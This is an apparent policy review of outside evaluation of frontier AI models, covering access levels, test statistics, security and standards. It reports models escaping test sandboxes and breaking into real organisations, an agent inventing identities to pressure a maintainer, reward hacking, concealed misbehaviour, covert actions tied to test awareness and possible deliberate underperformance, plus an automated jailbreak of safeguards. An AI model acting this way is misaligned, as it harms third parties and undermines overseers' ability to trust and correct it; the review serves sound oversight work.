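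### What outsiders cannot see, and what they might expose

A serious weakness of open scrutiny is that outsiders lack access to data and systems. Raji and colleagues, who advocate such scrutiny, regard this as the biggest vulnerability in AI auditing. An outsider can show that a chatbot gave a dangerous answer but cannot tell whether staff had warned about the problem or managers had ignored them. Outsiders usually start work after a model's release, and they cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally. Even with a public model, they can miss abilities that ordinary queries do not reveal.

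The record of successful outside audits may therefore be a poor guide to frontier AI. A family in Idaho knows when its benefits have fallen and can take the evidence to a lawyer. But a model's ability to help with a biological weapon may harm nobody until someone uses it, so journalists may have no complaint to investigate.

Open testing can also create dangers. A published jailbreak helps criminals as much as it helps the developer. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports. But the databases and companies that receive the reports do keep them, so some risk remains.

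The usual 90-day delay before publication helps only if the developer can fix the flaw in that time. If people have already downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot withdraw the flawed version, and the attack will still work on those copies after the delay. Some tests are hazardous even if nobody publishes the results, because a tester who gets a model to explain correctly how to make a pathogen now has the instructions. It is reasonable to require approved testers and secure facilities for such tests. Tests for racial bias or bad financial advice carry no comparable danger, so the same reason does not justify restricting them.

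## How much access evaluators need and whether it can be given safely

Even an approved tester in a secure facility will learn little about a model if the developer allows only ordinary queries for a few days. But developers have reason to limit access, because an outsider could leak or misuse anything it can see or change. An evaluator needs enough access to support the conclusions it wants to draw, and whether the developer can provide that safely depends largely on how the two parties set up the work.

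### Model, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things often grouped together as "access": use of the model, information about it, and time to test it.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. The developer can extend this well beyond what customers get by showing the raw chain of thought, supplying versions saved at different points in training, switching off its safety filters or providing a helpful-only model. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, observe some activations (the numbers that pass through the model's layers as it works) and fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples the evaluator chooses. With white-box access, the evaluator can see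 and change all the activations, choose a new objective for fine-tuning, and use gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would affect its output.

Information from the developer helps an evaluator interpret test results. If a model does badly on a test of dangerous chemistry, it may lack the knowledge, or the developer may have told it to avoid the subject in its system prompt (the model's standing instructions). An evaluator who has read the system prompt can check for such an instruction. Developers can also share their own test results in more or less detail. OpenAI once told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A developer could also share its methods, sample sizes and margins of error, or hand over full reports and transcripts.

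Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. These describe what an evaluator may see of one model and do with it, unlike the AI Assurance Levels, which grade confidence in an audit of a company.

| Level | Access to the model | Information, with examples | Tests it makes possible | Release it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal: system prompt, list of safeguards | Scored tasks, jailbreak attempts, reading the chain of thought | A minor update or a low-risk model |
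| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial: share of hazardous material in the training data, accuracy of the filters | Fine-tuning to bring out suppressed abilities, estimating rare answers from probabilities | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive: full internal test reports, controlled searches of the training data | Looking for signs of deception inside the model, changing its internals to see how its behaviour changes | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

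They believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU Code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

Researchers don't all define the levels in the table the same way. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, uses the same three levels but counts the raw chain of thought as grey-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box. In June METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the raw chain of thought and a version without guardrails. That would be AL1 model access under Charnock and colleagues' scheme and partly AL2 under RUSI's. Readers would learn more from a list of what the evaluator could do than from a level.

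### What queries miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and others, argues against relying on queries. As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, and their own assumptions influence which they choose. They may also mistake the cause of the model's behaviour if they don't know how the developer designed it.

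Suppose a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. An evaluator who can only query the model can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has been trained to withhold it. An evaluator with grey-box access could fine-tune the model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse, using examples unrelated to viruses. If the model then gives correct instructions, it very probably had the knowledge before the fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues cite Che and others (2025) as evidence that tampering with a model's internals can reveal dangerous abilities that queries miss.

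This evidence matters most for models that users can modify, either by downloading the weights or through the developer's paid fine-tuning service. If users can't modify a model, an ability that appears only after retraining may never reach ordinary users. The evidence still shows what a thief could do with stolen weights and what the public would face if the safeguards failed.

Queries also have a statistical limit. Imagine that an evaluator runs 300 independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, so the evaluator can't rule out a 1% rate with more than about 95% confidence. For *n* clean trials, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three:

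(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Some real failures are rarer than that. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, or about one run in 23,500. At this rate, an evaluator who ran 1,000 tests would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing at least one such case. This estimate is rough because the tests differed and four of the six runs involved the same organisation.

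Grey-box access can shorten some of this work. If a test depends on a single word, such as whether a model approves or rejects a payment, an evaluator can read the probability of "approve" directly. Without this access, the evaluator would have to ask the question about 300,000 times to have a good chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 answer. Reading probabilities helps much less when testing an agent, which takes hundreds of steps and can go wrong at any of them.

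### Models that recognise a test

The rule of three works only if a model behaves the same way in trials as it does in use. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and then more trials of the same kind can make it seem safer than it is. METR was already worried about this problem, called evaluation awareness, when it reviewed Opus 4, and it became METR's main disagreement with Anthropic over Opus 4.6.

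Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a collaboration with AVERI, makes the fullest argument that evaluators need to look inside models for this reason. Its clearest evidence is an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model while it worked and counted how often it took covert actions. When they removed remarks about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who relied on the original 13.2% would therefore have underestimated how often the model acted covertly when it was not reasoning about a test. Standard black-box access does not allow such editing.

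Reading the chain of thought isn't enough either, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for this in its Mythos Preview model with probes, which are simple detectors applied to the model's activations. Apollo Research reports that the probes found unspoken awareness of a test in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which the model mentioned being tested. Anthropic later used a tool that translates activations into text, and found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time.

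Those percentages are only as accurate as the detectors, and a model that notices a test may not change its behaviour. Anthropic's steering experiments are better evidence of whether it does. When the company suppressed the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common.

Apollo Research wants evaluators to have access to at least raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, models with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and activations. If a developer uses steering to make its own tests more realistic, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to use it too. More generally, it proposes giving them the same kinds of access the developer's staff used, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well. Apollo would benefit from these changes, but much of its evidence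 comes from the developers' own published work.

The parity rule is practical because the developer has already built the tools and nobody has to agree on a fixed list. But under this rule, a developer that never examines its models' internals would not have to give outsiders access to them.

METR reached a related conclusion after seeing GPT-5.6 Sol misbehave quite openly, for example by cheating on tasks. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to conceal misbehaviour. METR found this evidence partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved less, it might be better aligned or just better at evading the monitors. METR said that traditional testing before release cannot determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

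Evaluators can answer many questions without deep access. To find out whether a model helps novices plan a laboratory procedure, they mainly need the model's answers, preferably with the safeguards off. Deep access is most useful when they have to show that a model is not hiding anything.

### How long evaluators get

Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* (2026) describes a typical turnaround of about 48 to 72 hours, in which the company runs thousands of simulations or more on several models. The EU Code's norm is at least 20 business days.

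In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually use existing tests to find obvious weaknesses. They seldom have time to design new tests, adapt their software to the model or repeat a run that failed for technical reasons. They may therefore miss a dangerous ability, or they may overestimate how dangerous a model is because they don't have time to check a surprising score.

METR's work inside companies shows what evaluators can find with more time. In spring 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. That autumn, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that the testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. A tester with ordinary access to a new model could not have found them, because customers never encounter those monitors. METR records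 that its risk assessments across several companies took longer still, from February to March and from August to October 2026.

Longer tests take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The model can also change so much in 20 business days that the results apply to a version nobody will use. Developers could limit this problem by giving evaluators early versions and then a few days to check the final one. The case against longer tests is weaker for reviews of internal monitoring and company practices, which need not be tied to the release of one model.

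### What an outsider could steal or leak

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including people from developers and evaluators, to work out how each kind of access could help an attacker. Google supported the project, which covers closed models and private evaluators but not government institutes. These are some of its ratings:

| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
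|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Read its internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Change its internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| See test results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

A "high" rating means the attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that the attack is likely. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. They consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, because an attacker could use it to remove safeguards or plant a hidden fault. But every kind of access carries some risk. Even someone who can only send queries might use the answers to train a copy of the model, a technique called distillation.

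The ratings for accidental exposure show that evaluators' findings need guarding as well as a model's weights. Evaluators routinely produce lists of successful jailbreaks, and anyone could forward such a short document by mistake.

There is little public evidence on how often evaluators leak. Most of the cases Hurel and colleagues describe come from other settings, such as the theft of login tokens from a company that supplied a chatbot. The closest case to an evaluator leak is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, after which the full model, including its weights, appeared on a public file-sharing network. Attackers do target evaluators. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

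Hurel and colleagues focus on people who exploit access and people who make mistakes. They mention that the model itself might misbehave, but largely leave this aside. Two months after they published, that possibility became the most pressing problem in outside testing.

### The incidents of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July. It found signs of trouble that day and stopped all such tests, and by the next day it had identified three incidents.

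All three involved environments that Irregular had built. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them with access, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise.

In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 got into the company's systems and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised that the target was real but kept going. In another case, Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library. The software stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped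 when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest incidents dated from April, so roughly three months passed before anyone noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions themselves. OpenAI's models had also exploited a real website in Irregular's tests, and OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular told the company on 29 July. Irregular switched off the affected evaluation, reviewed its logs and later reported that it had fixed the problems.

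Irregular's and Anthropic's accounts don't entirely agree. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic describes three. Outsiders can't resolve the difference without the transcripts, which is a good reason for an independent review. Anthropic said it was discussing such a review with METR, which would include access to all the transcripts.

In a separate incident, UK AISI had deliberately connected models to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, to test what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 trials with seven models. In 10 trials, agents took 19 actions outside the permitted scope between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project,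 during which the agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days, because nobody had set up monitoring to watch the agents while they worked.

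UK AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and a faulty prompt sometimes led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Nobody had told the agent which uses of the internet were allowed. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough as models improved. The agent also sometimes broke the rules when it had all it needed to solve the task properly, so faulty prompts are only part of the explanation.

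Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some critics thought the models obviously should not have had open internet access, especially after the Hugging Face attack. Others objected to calling the models "rogue", since they had been pursuing a hacking task. The article also notes that UK AISI, unlike the two companies, released some of its prompts. This makes it easier for outsiders to judge which view is right.

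These incidents complicate the usual view that deeper access is more dangerous. Evaluators had switched off some safeguards, but that still counts as black-box access under Charnock and colleagues' scheme. The incidents did not require access to the models' weights or activations. Limiting evaluators to queries would not have protected the companies and volunteers affected, who had no part in the tests, because the danger came from what the models could reach.

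The incidents also show that even thousands of clean trials in one environment can be a poor guide to how often failures will occur in another. Irregular put its rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At UK AISI, Mythos 5 exceeded its permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The two organisations counted different things, but the gap is still very large.

Deeper access would help explain what happened. UK AISI could not establish when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world. A chain of thought offers clues, but a model can reason its way to a convenient conclusion. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the harmful software would be wrong if the internet were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic has been rerunning the models with small changes to the environment and examining their internal states to find out what they took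 to be true. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review such investigations, able to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then METR had documented 44 incidents in which developers' AI agents had broken out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against users' intentions.

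### Safer test environments

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. By the end of August it had resumed them, after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the main ones:

- Evaluators run the model in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, with no internet access by default. They check the seal before every evaluation.
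- Before the real test, they have the model try to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- They confirm that the task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for a way around the rules.
- The prompt states what is in scope, and gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as descriptions that may turn out to be false.
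- A monitor that knows the permitted scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes beyond it.

UK AISI is making similar changes. It has decided that staff must justify internet access each time, and it is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks work as intended.

Live monitoring will be the hardest part. In most workplaces, an attempt to steal a password is a warning sign, but in a cybersecurity test the evaluator may have asked for it. Irregular says that existing tools flag most of a model's legitimate actions, and that the real incidents usually came after hundreds of ordinary-looking steps. Monitoring therefore requires someone to define the boundary of each exercise clearly beforehand.

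Careful preparation also takes time, and an evaluator with 48 to 72 hours can hardly spend days testing its own sandbox. Short deadlines therefore make tests less safe as well as less thorough. Evaluators could do some of this preparation before the model arrives, but they would need the model itself to find out whether it can escape the sandbox.

Real attackers use the internet to download tools and research their targets, so a test without internet access may underestimate what a model can do for them. One compromise is to allow connections only to copies of useful websites or to an approved list of addresses. This would have prevented much of what happened in July while preserving some realism.

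Containment can't correct how the models themselves behave. In its first report, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, it described them as a failure of operational security and also identified two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

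### Protecting both sides' secrets

The new sandbox rules protect the outside world from the model. Other techniques protect the developer's secrets from the evaluator, and some also protect the evaluator's secrets from the developer.

A structured interface lets an evaluator request particular operations on a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. For example, an evaluator might submit a set of prompts and ask for the activations at one layer, which the developer's software would compute and return. This could provide much of the benefit of white-box access with less risk of theft. Enough detailed answers can still reveal parts of a model's design, but developers can reduce this risk by capping the number of requests and looking for suspicious patterns in them.

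The evaluator has to trust that the interface is connected to the right model. It also needs permission for each kind of request, so a poorly designed interface could block an experiment that turns out to be important.

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the people who operate the machine. The developer can load its model and the evaluator can load its questions, and neither can copy what the other has loaded. Keeping the questions private matters because a developer that sees a test can train its next model to pass it, which makes the test worthless. A government may also have questions too sensitive to show to a company.

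Google's "double-blind" pilot used an environment of this kind for a small model, but larger models are more demanding. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that such tools probably needed to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate. Secure enclaves, for example, still required everyone involved to be online at the same time.

Mutual privacy can also hinder monitoring, because a developer that cannot see the evaluator's questions may not be able to see the model's actions either. Anthropic uncovered the incidents at Irregular by searching its own transcripts. Monitoring hardly matters for a multiple-choice biology test, but someone needs to watch an agent with hacking tools. Under full privacy, that would have to be the evaluator or automated software inside the enclave.

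**Working on the developer's premises** needs less new technology. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already use document rooms, escorts and accounts that expire automatically. The main drawbacks are the time and travel required. Evaluators also have to work with whatever equipment the company provides, and six days is short for investigating a hack that lasted several days and involved many agents.

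An evaluator can confidentially read sensitive evidence that is redacted from the public version of a report, and then say publicly whether the redactions matter. In its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) examined all five of Anthropic's redactions, four made to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought one of the four contained commercially sensitive material but no intellectual property. It still concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk.

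When METR (2026) assessed four companies in early 2026, it wrote a private report for each. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but could not edit the public report, so METR could use confidential evidence without giving them control over its conclusions.

Hurel and colleagues add more familiar precautions, including security keys, limits on each person's permissions, contracts that require evaluators to delete data, and checks that old accounts no longer work. They make developers responsible for all the technical controls, and make developers and evaluators jointly responsible for most of the procedural and contractual ones. Events in July exposed a gap in that division, because the sandboxes belonged to the evaluators. Anthropic's new practices assign evaluators more of the technical work.

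Security requirements could become a barrier for small evaluators. A university group with a good idea for a test may not be able to afford the hardened sandbox, continuous monitoring and security assessment required for access to a model. If developers insist that every evaluator build its own secure environment, they may end up with the same few testers each time. Developers or government institutes could instead host secure environments that approved groups share. The host would need to let those groups bring their own tests and keep their own copy of the results, because otherwise it could control what they find.

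## Whether evaluation methods are ready to be standardised

Two competent evaluators can have the same access to the same model and still report different results. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR first estimated GPT-5.4's "time horizon" at about 13 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a loophole without doing the intended work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator who hadn't read the transcripts could have published the higher figure in good faith.

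A standard could require evaluators to look for reward hacking and report both figures. It would be much harder for a standard to settle which shortcuts count as cheating, or whether the tasks measure anything that matters outside the test.

### What makes scores differ

Many differences in evaluation results come from the harness, meaning the software, tools and settings around the model. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's long hacking exercises when the harness used "compaction", which keeps the relevant parts of earlier work as the record grows. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model.

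Evaluation results also depend on the computing budget. In a UK AISI test on simulated computer networks, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even the better score was a lower limit on what the model could do. A small non-profit and a government institute could therefore follow the same procedure correctly and get different results because one could afford more computing time.

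OpenAI suggests that evaluators also consider reporting the expected cost of each success. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $20, an attacker would spend about $1,000 per success. That may be cheap for a criminal, even though a 2% success rate sounds reassuring.

Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, also affects tests of safeguards. UK AISI's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the jailbreak automatically and kept it in place when the safeguards blocked a request. A tester who only typed requests by hand might have concluded that the safeguards were much stronger.

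Contamination raises test scores. It occurs when a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data, or when the model finds them online during the test. Outsiders can rarely measure the effect directly because they can't search the training data. They can check whether a model reproduces details of a task before solving it, but private or newly written questions protect better against contamination. In July 2026 NIST announced a voluntary programme that grades models on exclusive data, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The programme starts with few datasets, and NIST has warned against reading too much into early results, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Other evaluators also can't inspect private questions for mistakes.

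Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes how grading errors in τ-bench, a test of AI agents in customer service, distorted a measurement of whether agents could tell when they were likely to fail. Some agents had solved a task and were rightly confident, but the faulty answer key made them look overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks they had verified, almost every agent's score on this measure improved.

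The same researchers ran 14 frontier models through more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. Agents often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next under identical conditions. An agent with 70% accuracy might always fail the same 30% of tasks, which users could then avoid, or it might fail unpredictably on any task. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish these cases. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability barely improved. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they don't cover models released in 2026.

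A model's awareness of being tested is harder to correct for. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by letting it understand that high scores might block its release or lead the developer to remove the ability being tested. The model still answered correctly at least 99.6% of the time on every version of the test. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to underperform, and in none of the comparison samples. One evaluator could reasonably conclude from these scores that the model doesn't underperform on purpose, while another could reply that it may have behaved well because it recognised a test of honesty.

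### When a six-point difference is not a difference

Even when two evaluators use identical methods, chance can separate their results. Suppose the first gives a model 200 questions and it gets 30% right. If *p* is the score and *n* the number of questions, the standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary by chance, is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.30 × 0.70/200) ≈ 0.032

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 6 percentage points either way. The evaluator can say only that the model's true score on questions of this kind is probably between 24% and 36%.

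A second evaluator draws 200 different questions from the same pool and reports 36%. Its own margin is nearly 7 points. To compare the two scores, the evaluators have to combine both uncertainties:

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.36 × 0.64/200) ≈ 0.092

The gap would need to exceed about 9 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. If the model's true score were the same in both tests, chance alone would produce a gap of 6 points or more about one time in five, so the evaluators have not shown a difference. Each would need nearly 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 6-point difference.

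Evaluators could make better comparisons by using the same 200 questions and comparing the answers one by one, which removes much of the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. The calculation also depends on what they want to know. Researchers at Princeton University note that NIST separates the chance that comes from randomness in the model's answers from the chance that comes from which questions are on the test. Evaluators need to account for the second source only if they want to generalise beyond those 200 questions to virology or hacking as a whole.

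NIST's statistical guidance on AI evaluation, NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two measures of accuracy that may differ and need to be calculated separately, Executive Gov reports. In NIST's tests on data from 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks, its methods often quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

These calculations account for chance but not for the choice of harness, budget or prompt, which can easily change a score by more than 6 points. If an evaluator's harness is poor, using ten times as many questions would make the score more precise, but it would still be too low.

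### The international network's guide, step by step

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, completed its first guide for third-party evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide covers tests scored by software, often with another language model as the judge. It assumes that evaluators are using existing tests.

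An evaluator might want to know whether a model could help a novice fix a failed virology experiment. Under the guide, the evaluator first writes down the objective, because judging whether one model is dangerous calls for different choices from ranking five models for a customer.

The next step is to define the construct, the specific ability the test should measure. "Finding the likely cause of failure in a described laboratory procedure" is specific enough to test, but "knowledge of biology" is too vague. The evaluator should also state what the definition excludes, such as manual skill, and measure any component skills separately. The evaluator then has to justify the test's construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability as defined. For example, it might compare the model's score with those of trained virologists.

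To choose a test, the evaluator surveys public benchmarks and reads some of their questions. It checks whether each benchmark measures the ability directly or only something related to it. It also rules out "saturated" benchmarks, on which the best models all score too highly to be told apart.

The guide warns that automating scoring can push evaluators towards testing abilities that are easy for a machine to mark. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, for example, but a novice in a laboratory doesn't have a list of answers to choose from. Evaluators should therefore decide explicitly whether automation suits the ability they want to measure, and check a sample of the automatic marks against human judgement.

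The evaluator then designs the protocol, which sets out how to prompt the model and score its answers. The scoring has to be the same for every model, but the prompts can differ, because a prompt that suits one model may be unfair to another if the aim is to find out what each can do at its best. This is sensible, but it means two evaluators can both follow the guide, use different prompts and get different scores.

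The next step is elicitation, in which the evaluator tries different instructions and settings and records what it changed and why. It should use separate questions for this and for the final result, or it may end up with a prompt that works only on the questions it was tested on. The network calls failure to separate the two sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests a handful of questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

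Following this advice makes the result of a small test less precise. A 200-question benchmark would have only 40 to 60 questions left for the final result, and the margin of error on a 30% score would grow from about 6 percentage points to between 12 and 14. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a very large benchmark doesn't need to set aside such a large share for tuning. But questions about dangerous biology have to be written by specialists, which makes a large benchmark harder to build, so evaluators may have to choose between good elicitation and a precise score.

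Scores also depend on how the evaluator combines repeated attempts. Under "pass@*k*", a model passes a question if any of its *k* attempts succeeds. If a model has a 30% chance of success on every attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. One evaluator could therefore report 30% and another 83% for the same ability. The higher figure may suit a threat in which an attacker can try repeatedly and recognise success, while the lower one suits a task where the first answer has to be right.

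Before the full run, the evaluator should try the test on a few questions to catch errors. It should keep complete logs of the model's answers and the automatic judge's decisions, and record the model version, code version, settings and the company hosting the model. Setting a model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, so repeated runs are still useful.

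Throughout the evaluation, the evaluator debugs by reading transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, and looking for cheating, refusals and signs that the model has detected the test. It also compares its early results with the developer's published scores, because a large gap may mean that the host is running a degraded version of the model. This check could have caught the substitution of weaker models that Brundage and colleagues describe. But an evaluator that investigates only results that differ from the developer's will miss any mistake that both have made.

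### What the guide omits, and where NIST's draft stands

The guide does not cover agents, red-teaming, human uplift studies or tests of how a model tends to behave. It also does not explain how to build a new test or interpret results. The network started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run these first.

That is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves out much of the work that matters most for frontier models. METR's time horizons and UK AISI's simulated networks both involve agents, and the disagreement over Apollo's results is about interpretation. Many of the guide's practices, such as keeping logs, apply to agents too. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's next guides will pay particular attention to agents.

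The network also does not say which steps an evaluator with little money can skip. France's institute has suggested working out which results would change a decision, then starting with light tests. This approach resembles UK AISI's tiers of testing and has the same weakness.

The network based much of its advice on NIST AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices. NIST released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The network was still citing the draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since.

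The two documents overlap heavily on objectives, choice of test and protocol. The network adds advice for third-party evaluators, particularly on elicitation, while NIST has a section on analysing and reporting results. As Smith (2026) explains in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST wants evaluators to give margins of error and avoid claims that go beyond what a test covered. It considers automated benchmarks most suitable for structured tasks with verifiable answers, and less suitable for subjective or changing tasks.

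Researchers at Princeton University support the draft but want it to treat reliability as a goal in its own right. They would make repeated runs a basic requirement and have evaluators reword prompts, introduce technical faults and report how bad the worst failures were. Their case is strongest for agents that act without supervision, because a rare failure might delete a company's database. The drawback is that running every task five times takes five times the computing budget, and variations add more.

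NIST has since begun to fill one of the gaps in the network's guide. On 24 November it published a first draft on measuring uplift and invited comments until 22 February 2027, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces. ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the US administration's name for AI.)

### Two standards for reporting

Evaluators who can't agree on one method can still describe what they did in enough detail for others to compare their methods. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts and, in August 2025, proposed a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. OpenAI published its playbook nine months later, when agents had become more important.

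| What a report should disclose | STREAM | OpenAI's playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The threat the test relates to, and any results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out | Whether the test estimates an ability, compares models or tests safeguards |
| Set-up | Model version, active safeguards, elicitation methods | The same, plus harness, tools and budget in tokens, attempts, time and money |
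| Scoring | Number and type of questions, how graders worked and how far they agreed | How any cheating or other distortion affected the score |
| Checks on the result | Margins of error, number of runs, human or other comparison | Reward hacking, refusals, contamination, deliberate underperformance, awareness of the test |
| Interpretation | What would prove the conclusion wrong, time allowed before release, notable disagreements | How closely the test matches the broader claim |

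STREAM is better at connecting a score to a decision. It calls for developers to state in advance which score would rule out a danger, which makes it harder for them to change the threshold after seeing the result. It also covers whether anyone had time to consider the findings before release and whether the people involved disagreed, neither of which is on OpenAI's list. OpenAI's list is more useful for evaluating agents because it includes the token budget, which readers need to interpret a result like UK AISI's.

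Small changes to a test can matter as much as budgets. When evaluating its o3 model, OpenAI made the multiple-choice questions in a public test of laboratory protocols open-ended. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can compare the result with other scores only if they know exactly what OpenAI changed.

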